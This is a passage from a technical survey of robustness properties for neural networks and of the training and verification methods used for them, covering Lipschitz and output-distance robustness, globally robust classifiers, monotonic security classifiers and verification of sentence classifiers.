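One of the drone properties limits how much the output may change relative to the change in the input. Papers on image classification call this robustness, but they also use the word for keeping the same label, a high confidence or a nearly constant output. Casadio and colleagues found that training methods said to produce robustness aim at different ones of these four properties. An early version of their study, *Property-driven Training*, dates from 2021, and the 2022 version added results from a verifier.

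### Four formulas and the methods that aim at them

All four properties have the same precondition, that $x'$ lies within epsilon of a data point $x$ with label $y$. They differ in the postcondition. The last column gives the training method that Casadio and colleagues associate with each property.

| Property | Postcondition | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | $\arg\max_k f_k(x')=y$ | Data augmentation |
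| Strong classification robustness | $p_y(x')\ge\eta$ | DL2's logical loss |
| Output-distance robustness | $\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert\le\delta$ | Adversarial training |
| Lipschitz robustness | $\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert\le L\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$ | Lipschitz training |

Data augmentation adds altered copies of each image, with the original label, to the training set. Adversarial training never brings its loss to zero throughout the ball, so Casadio and colleagues assume some tolerance $\delta$, which is why it is in the third row. DL2 can also train toward output-distance and Lipschitz robustness.

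The four properties are different, but the last column is less convincing. Data augmentation and adversarial training both lower the cross-entropy between the label and the output at altered images. They differ in how they choose those images, and neither compares the output with $f(x)$. As shown earlier, limiting the cross-entropy is equivalent to setting a minimum probability for the correct class, which is strong classification robustness. The third row better describes TRADES and virtual adversarial training.

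Later work kept these distinctions. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) treats classification, output-distance and Lipschitz robustness as separate decision problems. Flinkow and colleagues (2025) point out that most verification work targets classification robustness, although training for one kind of robustness does not necessarily produce another.

### Which properties imply which

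Lipschitz robustness implies output-distance robustness. If it holds with constant $L$, then for every $x'$ in the ball

$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|\le L\,\|x'-x\|\le L\epsilon$$

so output-distance robustness holds with $\delta=\epsilon L$. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $L=10$, the output moves by at most 1.

The converse fails. Suppose a network with one input outputs 0 at $x$, and the output rises linearly to 10 at a distance of 0.001 from $x$, then stays at 10. The output never changes by more than 10, but Lipschitz robustness holds only if $L$ is at least $10/0.001=10{,}000$. Shortening the ramp raises the minimum $L$ without limit, so knowing $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ gives no bound on $L$.

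The 2022 version makes the stronger claim that some models with output-distance robustness have no valid $L$. This is true of functions with a sudden jump, but not of ordinary feed-forward networks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that every feed-forward network made of standard layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, unless it contains attention layers.

Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if $\eta$ is above 0.5, because the other classes' probabilities then sum to less than 0.5. The implication fails at a threshold of 0.4, because the probabilities could be 0.40 for the correct class, 0.45 for a rival and 0.15 for a third class. Classification robustness doesn't imply strong classification robustness either. With ten classes, the correct class can have the highest probability at only 0.11 if every other class has just under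 0.10.

This proof depends on the outputs being probabilities. The networks that Casadio and colleagues tested output scores clipped to between −100 and 100, because their verifier, Marabou, does not support softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. If they applied their threshold of 0.52 to these scores, as the setup suggests, a network could meet the threshold and still change the label.

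### Why the two families cannot be ordered

There is no such implication between the two properties about the correct class and the two about movement of the output. Casadio and colleagues show this with two hypothetical images of a 7, to which the network gives an 85% and a 51% probability of being a 7. The table adds a tolerance of 10 percentage points for output-distance robustness.

| Probability of "7", before and after a small change | Label stays "7"? | Output within tolerance? |
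|---|---|---|
| 85% → 83% | Yes | Yes |
| 85% → 45% | No | No |
| 51% → 91% | Yes | No |
| 51% → 49% | No | Yes |

The last two rows show that neither definition implies the other. When an image is classified with 85% confidence, an output within the tolerance keeps its label, because the probability cannot fall below 75%. But a fall from 85% to 55% also keeps the label, and it exceeds the tolerance. Casadio and colleagues' conclusion that the definitions agree on confident images and disagree on uncertain ones is therefore only partly right.

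The same reasoning applies to scores. If no score changes by more than $\delta$, the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class shrinks by at most $2\delta$. Output-distance robustness therefore implies classification robustness for every image on which the correct class leads by more than $2\delta$.

Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding both classification properties where possible. They argue that a small change to an ambiguous image should be allowed to alter its label, while a jump in confidence from 51% to 91% is a mistake that classification robustness overlooks. Requiring a fixed label can also be contradictory. If two images with different labels are less than $2\epsilon$ apart, their $\epsilon$-balls overlap, and no classifier can give both labels to the inputs in the overlap. Limiting how far the output can move doesn't cause this conflict.

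This argument relies on the network's 51% being a fair measure of how ambiguous the image is. If the image is clearly a 7, the rise to 91% is an improvement, and the change to 49% is the error that matters. Classification robustness assumes that data points lie away from the boundaries between classes, and Casadio and colleagues accept that this assumption is usually valid for datasets with one label per image.

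### The label or the network's own output as the reference

The 2021 version defines output-distance and Lipschitz robustness with the label $y$, although Casadio and colleagues go on to recommend $f(x)$ instead. The 2022 version uses $f(x)$. This choice changes which outputs the logical loss penalizes.

Only a loss that uses the label penalizes a network for giving the same wrong answer throughout the ball. A loss that uses the label also differs from one that doesn't when the network's answer is right but uncertain.

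Suppose the network assigns a probability of 60% to the correct label for an image of a 7, and a small change to the image raises this to 75%. The change reduces a loss that compares the output with the label, but increases one that compares it with the network's output on the original image, and training on the second loss pulls the two outputs together. Using the label as the target therefore trains the network to be correct throughout the region, whereas using its own output trains it to be consistent there.

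Using the label as the reference also makes Lipschitz robustness almost impossible to satisfy. At $x'=x$ the permitted distance is $L\cdot 0=0$, so the output would have to equal the label exactly. If the reference is $f(x)$, the condition always holds at that point.

Both versions of the study list the same accuracies for the networks trained with logical losses, even though their definitions differ. The two versions evidently describe the same networks, so at least one misdescribes the property those networks were trained on.

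### What the verifier proved

For the 2022 version, Casadio and colleagues trained networks on Fashion-MNIST and the German traffic signs dataset. Each network had one hidden layer of only 30 neurons, to make verification feasible. Training used DL2's losses with PGD. The settings were $\epsilon=0.1$, $\delta=10$ and $L=10$, with all distances measured by the largest change in any coordinate. Marabou then checked 200 test images from each dataset. Each column shows the property used in training, and each figure is the percentage of images for which Marabou proved the property in that row.

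| Property checked | Dataset | Ordinary training | Strong classification | Output distance | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Fashion-MNIST | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| | Traffic signs | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Output distance | Fashion-MNIST | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| | Traffic signs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |
| Lipschitz | Fashion-MNIST | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Traffic signs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

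After ordinary training, the properties held on between 0 and 1.5% of images. Random sampling did not reveal this, since in the same study output-distance robustness held at 100% of random inputs and strong classification robustness at more than 98%.

Networks trained for Lipschitz robustness satisfied output-distance robustness more often than networks trained directly for output distance. Casadio and colleagues conclude that engineers should train for the stronger property to verify the weaker one. However, the Lipschitz target was also stricter. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $L=10$, it limits the output's movement to 1, while the output-distance target, with $\delta=10$, allows 10. DL2's loss for output distance stops correcting the network once the movement is below 10, so it leaves no safety margin. Training for output distance with $\delta=1$ would have shown how much of the benefit came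 from the Lipschitz formula and how much from the tighter limit.

Strong classification robustness should have helped with classification robustness, but the experiment provides no real evidence that it did. Casadio and colleagues cite the table as confirmation, although the increases from 1.5% to 2.0% and from 0.5% to 1.0% are each a difference of one image in 200.

Lipschitz training raised verified classification robustness to 34% on Fashion-MNIST but only 4.5% on the traffic signs, even though 97% of the traffic sign images satisfied the limit on how far the outputs could move. Small margins between the highest score and the others could explain the gap between 97% and 4.5%. Dividing all of a network's scores by ten makes its outputs move a tenth as far, but it also shrinks these margins to a tenth. This makes the limit easier to satisfy without changing any label or making it more robust.

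### Why no network satisfied the Lipschitz property

None of the networks satisfied Lipschitz robustness on any image. The requirement is strict because it applies even to tiny changes. Close to an image, a ReLU network is usually linear, so the most a score can change per unit of distance is the sum of the absolute values of its gradient over all the pixels. With $L=10$ and 784 pixels, these absolute values must average no more than about 0.013.

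The row of zeros may also have a technical cause. If the check used the label as its reference, as in the 2021 definition, almost any network would fail at the original image. Even with $f(x)$ as the reference, both sides of the inequality are zero at that image, so a solver that counts equality as a violation would always find a counterexample. Results were slightly better under attack, as the larger Fashion-MNIST network trained for Lipschitz robustness (100 hidden neurons) withstood some attacks on that property.

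Casadio and colleagues conclude that verifying Lipschitz robustness is not yet feasible with solvers such as Marabou. Part of the difficulty is that these solvers restrict what a specification can contain. According to *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for Vehicle, a language for writing network properties, Marabou allows the network to appear only once in a specification. If one input is a fixed image, a program can compute $f(x)$ beforehand and enter it as a list of constants, but this is not possible if both inputs vary, as in DL2's version of the property.

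### The comparison with adversarial training

In the 2021 version, plain adversarial training produced lower accuracy on unaltered images than training with DL2's loss for output distance. The control run described earlier showed that most of the difference came from keeping the ordinary loss and giving the attacked inputs a low weight. Lipschitz training, which also kept the ordinary loss, reached 86.6% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 93.1% on the traffic signs, compared with 85.1% and 83.5% for adversarial training.

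The small size of the networks may also have put adversarial training at a disadvantage. They had only 100 hidden neurons, and Mądry and colleagues had found that adversarial training works poorly on small networks. Casadio and colleagues report one accuracy per method, with no measure of how much it varies between runs.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) uses a cleaner design. For each of three final classification layers, it trains the same network with and without a Lipschitz loss, so any difference between two networks with the same final layer comes from the loss.

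Casadio and colleagues' attack results fit the logical analysis. Training for strong classification robustness did not help against attacks on output distance. The Lipschitz loss gave the best average protection of the logical losses, although adversarial training did better against attacks on output distance and on strong classification. Small networks trained using data augmentation, with two extra copies per image, were easier to attack than those trained ordinarily. Augmentation helped an 18-layer network, but less than the other methods did.

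### Searching for the steepest pair of inputs

Lipschitz training can use an inner search, as adversarial training does, or restrict the weights so that no search is needed. The simplest approach penalizes only pairs of training images, without a search or weight restrictions. Flinkow and colleagues (2023) report that DL2 raised the share of Fashion-MNIST pairs that met such a limit from 5.62% to 99.78%. That share doesn't measure how steeply the output changes at inputs between the images.

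Bungert, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP*, search for the pair of inputs with the steepest change between them. Their objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T}L(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda\,\sup_{x,x'}\frac{\|f_\theta(x)-f_\theta(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

The second term is the network's Lipschitz constant, the smallest $L$ that works for every pair of inputs. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so CLIP estimates it from a set of pairs that it keeps updating.

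1. Move both inputs of each pair in the direction that raises the ratio.
2. Update the weights to lower the prediction loss plus $\lambda$ times the largest ratio in the set.
3. Raise $\lambda$ if accuracy on the training data is above a chosen target, and lower it otherwise.

A search that moves both inputs can find steep places that a search from a fixed image would miss. For $f(x)=x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1, the ratio is $x+x'$. At 0.2 and 0.3 the ratio is 0.5, and it approaches the true constant of 2 as both points move toward 1. If one point stays fixed at 0.2, the ratio cannot exceed 1.2.

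Bungert and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of the best solution never rises as $\lambda$ increases, while the prediction loss never falls. In the limit of very large $\lambda$, the network gives the same output for every input. The table shows test accuracy in percent, with PGD changes of up to 2 in straight-line distance. The target accuracy on the training data was 90% for both penalized methods.

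| Dataset | Training method | Original images | Random noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 89.8 | 71.8 | 25.3 |
| | Penalty on large weights | 89.7 | 71.9 | 24.8 |
| | CLIP | 91.6 | 78.0 | 36.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 92.0 | 25.7 | 1.9 |
| | Penalty on large weights | 89.6 | 28.1 | 6.0 |
| | CLIP | 88.9 | 23.3 | 13.0 |

CLIP resisted attacks better than the other two methods but was slightly worse against noise on Fashion-MNIST. With a target of 95% on MNIST, it gave no protection beyond ordinary training. The experiment does not include adversarial training, so it does not test whether searching over pairs works better than searching around each image. CLIP's search can miss the steepest pair, so its estimate may be lower than the true constant and proves nothing about the network.

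### Building the limit into the weights

Restricting the weights gives an upper bound instead. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f_K\circ\dots\circ f_1)\le\prod_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{Lip}(f_k)$$

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch an input, which is the matrix's largest singular value. A ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

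The bound can be far too high, which is why Bungert and colleagues avoid it. A two-layer network can compute $|x|$ as $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. Each layer can stretch an input by $\sqrt2$, so the bound is 2, although the true constant is 1. Ten such networks in sequence would make the bound 1,024 times too high.

Researchers therefore often use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every input. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain them or other matrices that never lengthen an input:

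- a penalty such as $\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2$, which pulls each matrix $W$ toward orthogonality but leaves the limit approximate
- a formula that turns unrestricted parameters into a matrix that meets the limit
- an optimizer that moves only among orthogonal matrices

With a known constant $L$ for straight-line distance, a single evaluation of the network gives a guaranteed radius within which the label cannot change:

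$$r(x)=\frac{s_y(x)-\max_{k\ne y}s_k(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

This is the earlier argument about leads, with $\sqrt2$ in place of 2 because distance is measured differently. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network has a lead of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image but loses it within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a constant of 1 has a lead of only 0.34 on the same image, but this guarantees a radius of about 0.24.

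Training then has to enlarge the lead, for instance with the loss $\max(0,\sqrt2L\epsilon-\text{lead})$. DL2 gives the same loss for the condition that the lead is at least $\sqrt2L\epsilon$ at the original image. With the limit on the weights, meeting this condition at one point guarantees the property over the whole ball, so training needs no inner search. Because the limit holds for every pair of inputs, it can also support guarantees over the whole input domain.

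In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) train the largest networks of this kind, with up to two billion parameters, and keep the matrices orthogonal throughout. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least the listed size. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
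|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 with synthetic images | 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 with synthetic images | 108/255 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

On ImageNet at the smaller radius, the previous best was 40.7%, from a much smaller network trained with additional synthetic images. These figures are proved, while RobustBench's come from testing with attacks, but the proofs cover much smaller changes to the image. If all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image change equally, a straight-line distance of 36/255 allows each to move by about 0.65 on the scale from 0 to 255, whereas RobustBench allows 8.

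Another approach calculates a tighter bound for the whole network with semidefinite programming, a form of optimization over matrices. This requires a lot of computation for large networks, so *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) replaces one large constraint with smaller ones for each layer, projected onto random subspaces.

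Choosing $L$ remains awkward. Casadio and colleagues call Lipschitz robustness the most desirable of the four properties but the hardest to interpret, because few people could say what it means for probabilities to change at most twice as much as pixels. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) adjusts $L$ during training until the network's confidence matches its accuracy on held-out data. In one experiment, the best match came at about 32 rather than the customary 1. The paper also shows that rescaling a finished network's scores changes $L$ and the lead by the same factor, which leaves the guaranteed radius unchanged, so a small $L$ alone is not evidence of robustness.

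Two limitations remain in 2026. Standard attention layers, the core of language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Certification programs can also contain errors, and Brau and colleagues describe one that certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius. A common method for computing a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes $L$ too small and the guaranteed radius too large. Methods that approach it from above avoid this error.

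## Properties over the whole input domain, from 2021: beyond the neighbourhoods of training points

A Lipschitz limit built into the weights holds for every pair of inputs, however far they are from the training data, whereas most other robustness guarantees hold only close to known examples. Since the 1990s, researchers have also trained classifiers to be monotonic over the whole input domain, so that raising a certain input never lowers the output. In 2021, two studies extended training over the whole domain to robustness with an option to abstain and to a set of rules for detecting attackers. Classification robustness cannot hold everywhere, so robustness first had to be redefined.

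### Three kinds of input region

Flinkow and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of region, which differ in how they depend on the data.

| Region | How the data shape it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-ball | The data fix the centre but not the size or shape | Every image within 0.3 per pixel of a given 7 |
| Fitted box | The data fix the position, size and shape | A box around several wordings of one question |
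| Global region | Not at all | Every possible Twitter account |

DL2's "global" constraints, which cover small balls around single images, would count as local in most later papers.

Local training leaves most of the input domain unconstrained. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and a ball that lets each pixel move by 0.3 takes up at most $0.6^{784}$ of the space of possible images, so all the balls together cover less than $10^{-169}$ of it. Volume is a crude measure, since almost all possible images are meaningless noise. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a network should never receive such inputs in normal operation, so there is no reason to require any particular behaviour on them.

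Testing robustness only around test examples is reasonable for a digit classifier, but less so for a spam filter. As Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021), the data in security applications change over time, and attackers can choose inputs unlike the test examples. A filter may be robust around nearly all its test examples and still be easy to evade with other inputs.

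### Why no useful classifier keeps its label everywhere

The obvious global property extends classification robustness to every pair of nearby inputs:

$$\forall x,x'.\;\;\|x-x'\|\le\epsilon\;\rightarrow\;\text{class}(x)=\text{class}(x')$$

Suppose an MNIST classifier satisfies this property with an epsilon of 0.3, and that it labels one image "1" and another "7". No pixel differs by more than 1 between the two images, so we can move from the first to the second in four equal steps that each change every pixel by at most 0.25. Each step is smaller than epsilon, so the property requires the label to stay the same. The second image would then also be labelled "1", a contradiction. A classifier can therefore satisfy the property only by giving every image the same label.

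The argument works in any connected domain, because a finite number of steps no longer than epsilon can join any two inputs, however small epsilon is. A classifier that uses two labels must have a boundary between them, and every input closer than epsilon to the boundary has a neighbour with a different label. Training can move the boundary away from the data but cannot remove it. A thorough search of the whole domain would always find counterexamples, and training on them would push the network toward giving every input the same label.

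### An extra answer near the boundary

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) lets the classifier abstain. Two inputs within epsilon of each other must get the same label unless the network abstains on at least one of them. The network therefore abstains throughout a band at least epsilon wide between any two classes.

Their networks, called GloRo Nets, compute a score for abstaining from a Lipschitz bound. Let $j$ be the class with the highest score, and let $K_i$ limit how much class $i$'s score can change per unit of distance. The abstain score is

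$$s_\bot(x)=\max_{i\ne j}\big(s_i(x)+(K_i+K_j)\,\epsilon\big)$$

This assumes that the top class falls and its rival rises as fast as the bounds allow. Suppose there are two classes, each with $K=2$, and $\epsilon=0.5$, so the allowance is 2. If the lower score is 2, the abstain score is 4, so the network answers when the top score is 5 and abstains when it is 3.

An answer on an input guarantees that the original classifier's label cannot change within epsilon of that input. Half that radius is enough for the global property at distance epsilon, because if two inputs within epsilon of each other had different answers, the point halfway between them would need both labels.

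Training treats "abstain" as an extra class that is never correct and minimizes the usual cross-entropy, with no inner search. The loss is low only if the correct class scores higher than both the abstain class and the other classes, which also encourages the network's outputs to change more slowly as the input changes. Leino and colleagues got better results from a variant of TRADES that uses the abstain score in place of an attack.

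The table gives percentages of test images, with changes measured by straight-line distance. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and radius | Ordinary training: accuracy | GloRo: accuracy | GloRo: under PGD | GloRo: certified | Best earlier method: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 94.0 |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 81.9 | 62.8 | 47.9 |
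| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 85.7 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 | 51.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 35.9 | 35.5 | 32.3 | 22.4 | 20.1 |

Adding the abstain score makes any network satisfy the global property, even one with random weights, because it can abstain everywhere. With ordinary training, certified accuracy was 0% in all four cases. The useful measure is therefore how often the network gives a correct answer on real data. LipNeXt has since raised this figure to 73.2% on CIFAR-10 at the same radius.

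Leino and colleagues prove that using one Lipschitz bound for the whole domain need not be wasteful, even when a network is steep in only a few places. If local bounds can certify a finite set of points, some other classifier gives those points the same labels and can certify them with a single global bound. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find this classifier, but their training method reduced the global bound on CIFAR-10 to 15.8, compared with about 12 million after ordinary training.

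### Robustness only for confident answers

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, keep the original classes and exempt uncertain answers:

$$\forall x,x'.\;\;\|x-x'\|\le\epsilon\;\land\;\text{conf}(x)>\kappa\;\rightarrow\;\text{class}(x)=\text{class}(x')$$

The confidence, $\text{conf}(x)$, is the highest class probability. The network may now change its label on the way from the "1" to the "7", provided its confidence has first fallen to $\kappa$ or below. The same formula expresses fairness if the sensitive attribute can change freely. Earlier fairness verifiers divided the domain by categorical attributes and compared only people in the same part, so a difference in income alone could never change a decision.

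Athavale and colleagues check the property by giving the verifier Marabou two copies of the network and approximating the softmax with straight segments. They tested four networks with up to 50 neurons. For a German credit network, the verifier found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. It proved robustness for the Adult, Law School and Compas networks at every threshold above 0.5, within 50 seconds. Fairness was harder to prove. When ethnicity could vary, the Compas network had counterexamples even at a threshold of 0.99, and a proof at 0.999 took almost three hours.

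The proofs may have been easy partly because the networks were uninformative. The Adult network was 77% accurate, but always predicting the lower income class would be about 76% accurate on that dataset. A network that nearly always gives the same answer has little decision boundary, and so few places where it could violate the property.

The approximation also becomes less precise with more classes. For $n$ classes, it can understate the confidence by up to

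$$\frac{n-2}{(\sqrt{n-1}+1)^2}+0.01$$

For two classes this is only 0.01, but for ten it is 0.51. A true confidence of 0.99 could then appear as 0.48, but the method's soundness proof requires an approximate confidence above one half. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) introduces another verifier, TwoSafe, and compares it with the earlier one, which often reported false counterexamples. Whenever TwoSafe proved a network safe and the earlier tool reported a counterexample, manual inspection showed that the counterexample was false.

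Both tools check networks after training. Training for the property would raise the same problem as for the stable controllers, because training can change the network's confidence, which is the precondition. The framework of Flinkow and colleagues (2025) does not allow such a precondition, but an equivalent postcondition is "the confidence is at most $\kappa$, or the class stays the same". With $\kappa=0.75$, a confidence of 0.9 and a rival class leading by 2 at the neighbouring input, DL2's loss is $(0.9-0.75)\times2=0.3$. Training can bring this to zero by correcting the predicted class or by lowering the confidence. Lower confidence is appropriate for an ambiguous image but not for a clear one, so the prediction loss would have to keep the network from becoming uncertain about everything.

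### Letting the output change gradually

Lipschitz robustness avoids the conflict without exempting any inputs. Suppose the probability of "7" rises steadily from 0.05 to 0.95 over the four steps between the two images. If some pixel changes by the full 1, the probability rises by 0.9 per unit of distance. A limit of $L=0.9$ allows this, even though the label changes along the way.

Output-distance robustness also avoids the conflict. When it holds over a whole convex domain, it is much closer to Lipschitz robustness than it is in a single ball. If the output moves by at most $\delta$ whenever the input moves by at most $\epsilon$, any longer distance $d$ can be divided into steps:

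$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le\delta\,\lceil d/\epsilon\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Only over distances shorter than epsilon can the output still be arbitrarily steep.

### Monotonicity and other rules for detecting attackers

Some rules are global by nature. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to detect cryptojacking, in which a website secretly uses its visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Such sites often run many background processes, called web workers. All else being equal, more web workers should never make a site look less suspicious. This is a monotonicity property. For a suspicion score $F$ and a feature $j$, it is

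$$\forall x,x'.\;\big[x_j\le x'_j\;\land\;x_i=x'_i\text{ for all }i\ne j\big]\rightarrow F(x)\le F(x')$$

Monotonicity doesn't conflict with having two classes, since the score can still cross the threshold in one direction. It can also make evasion expensive. Chen and colleagues found that Twitter accounts with more followers cost more on an underground forum. They required the spam score never to rise as the number of followers grows, so a spammer who wants to lower the score by adding followers has to pay for them.

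Their other four properties concern attacks that change several features or have no natural direction. A low-cost feature is one an attacker can easily change, such as the number of tweets.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Stability | Changing a low-cost feature moves the score by at most a constant $c$ |
| High confidence | If the probability of "malicious" is at least 0.98, changing low-cost features cannot make the verdict "benign" |
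| Redundancy | An attacker must change features in several low-cost groups at once to overturn such a verdict |
| Small neighbourhood | Changing every feature by up to $\epsilon$ standard deviations moves the score by at most $c\,\epsilon$ |

The high-confidence property is an earlier, one-sided version of the condition that Athavale and colleagues use. The stability property is weaker when its constant $c$ is larger. For spam accounts $c$ was 8, which is loose. With the usual logistic conversion, a score of 4 means a probability of 98.2%, and if the score falls by 8 to −4, the probability drops to 1.8%.

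The classifier is a sum of logical rules instead of a neural network. One rule might subtract 1.99 from the score if a site doesn't use WebAssembly (a format for fast code in browsers) and has at most one web worker. Training alternates between adding rules and repairing violations.

1. Add a decision tree, written as rules, to improve accuracy.
2. Run a verifier that searches all possible inputs for a pair that violates a property.
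3. If it finds one, add a constraint on the rules' values that rules out this violation.
4. Train for one pass through the data, projecting the values back so that they satisfy every constraint collected so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the verifier proves all the properties, then return to step 1.

In one example, the verifier finds that a site with one web worker scores higher than the same site with three. The first site's score comes from a rule with value $R_1$ and the second's from a rule with value $R_2$, so the new constraint is $R_1\le R_2$. All inputs that satisfy the same rules have the same score, so the constraint repairs every such pair, not just the one the verifier found. The loop always ends. It fails if the constraints contradict each other, but it found a classifier in every experiment.

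Chen and colleagues used data on 4,000 websites, 40,000 Twitter accounts and 422,672 links posted on Twitter. The table gives the percentage of malicious cases caught and of harmless cases wrongly flagged.

| Dataset | Classifier | Caught | False alarms | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptojacking | Ordinary boosted trees | 100 | 0.3 | 1 of 4 |
| | Trained for four properties | 100 | 3.2 | 4 of 4 |
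| Spam accounts | Ordinary boosted trees | 87.0 | 2.3 | 0 of 5 |
| | Trees with monotonicity built in | 86.7 | 2.7 | 1 of 5 |
| | Trained for five properties | 81.6 | 2.4 | 5 of 5 |
| Spam links | Ordinary boosted trees | 99.0 | 1.5 | 0 of 4 |
| | Trained for high confidence | 97.6 | 5.4 | 2 of 4 |

These proofs cover all possible inputs, so they are much stronger than certificates for a share of test examples. For cryptojacking, overall accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 98.4%, but false alarms rose about tenfold. Median training times were 25 minutes, 29 hours and 3 days for the three datasets, while ordinary boosted trees took one minute. For monotonicity alone, trees with that property built in did better than Chen and colleagues' general method, which caught 83.2% of spam accounts with 3.2% false alarms.

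They also trained neural networks with DL2, using PGD around the training examples. Of the 13 networks trained for a single property, 11 violated that property under a PGD attack. Chen and colleagues conclude that DL2 cannot produce global properties because it relies on adversarial training. The experiment does not show this, because the DL2 networks learned from searches around known examples, while the rule-based classifiers learned from counterexamples anywhere in the domain. Chen and colleagues did not test a DL2 loss with a search over the whole domain. Yang and colleagues' stable controllers show that PGD over a fixed box can produce networks that a verifier later proves correct.

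### Turning pairs of inputs into one box

As with fairness, a counterexample to monotonicity or global robustness is a pair of inputs. In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) give a general form for such properties, the hyperproperty, which relates a network's outputs for several inputs to each other.

Their method surrounds the network $f$ with two small auxiliary networks, which they construct by hand. The first, $G$, turns a point $w$ from a box $W$ into the inputs to compare. The second, $S$, gives a number that is nonnegative exactly when the outputs satisfy the requirement. For two inputs, the combined network is

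$$g(w)=S\big(x,x',f(x),f(x')\big)\quad\text{with}\quad(x,x')=G(w)$$

The hyperproperty holds exactly when $g(w)\ge0$ for every $w$ in the box, which is an ordinary property of a single network.

For global output-distance robustness, Boetius and Leue let $w$ consist of $x$ and a displacement $\tau$ whose coordinates all lie between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. They use $\tau$ instead of $x'$ because the limits on $x'$ depend on $x$, so the allowed pairs $(x, x')$ do not form a box. $G$ outputs $x$ and $x'$, where $x'$ is $x+\tau$ clipped to the input domain, and $S$ computes $\delta-\|f(x)-f(x')\|_\infty$. Fairness requires one copy of the network for each value of the sensitive attribute.

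Boetius and Leue designed this form for verifiers and report no experiments. It would suit training too, since PGD could search $W$ by clipping each coordinate, with $\max(0,-g(w))$ as the loss. For MNIST, the search would cover 1,568 dimensions instead of 784, and each step would run the network twice.

Their printed formula for monotonicity in feature $j$ leaves out the condition that the two inputs have equal values for every other feature. Without it, two inputs with the same value of feature $j$ would have to satisfy the inequality in both directions, so the output could not depend on any other feature. Generating both inputs with the same values for the other features would correct this.

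### Regions fitted to sentences

For text, neither a ball nor the whole domain works well. Some proposed laws would require a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when a user asks, and people can ask "Are you a robot?" in many ways. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, trained small classifiers to recognize such questions, and others for medical queries. A language model first turns each sentence into an embedding, which the classifier receives as 30 numbers. Almost no point in the embedding space corresponds to a sentence, so a proof for a small ball may cover no sentence except the one at its centre.

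Casadio and colleagues instead create variants of a sentence, embed them all and use the lowest and highest value of each coordinate as the bounds of a box. Suppose three variants have the two-dimensional embeddings (0.1, 0.2), (0.4, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.25). Their box measures 0.3 by 0.1 and has an area of 0.03. A square centred on the first point needs an epsilon of 0.3 to reach the others, so its sides are 0.6 long and its area is 0.36. Casadio and colleagues also make the boxes tighter by rotating the embedding space so that its axes follow the main directions in which the sentences vary. *ANTONIO* (2023) describes an earlier version of their software, tested only on the robot questions.

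The table shows results for networks without robustness training. "New sentences" is the percentage of automatically altered sentences that fall inside the regions. The last two columns give the percentage of regions that the verifiers ERAN and Marabou proved.

| Data | Region | Average volume | New sentences | ERAN | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | Cube, $\epsilon=0.005$ | $10^{-60}$ | 1.95 | 88.67 | – |
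| | Cube, $\epsilon=0.05$ | $10^{-30}$ | 38.47 | 0.00 | 1.79 |
| | Box around word changes | $1.3\times10^{-30}$ | 47.67 | 1.80 | 11.69 |
| Medical queries | Cube, $\epsilon=0.005$ | $10^{-60}$ | 0.09 | 97.86 | – |
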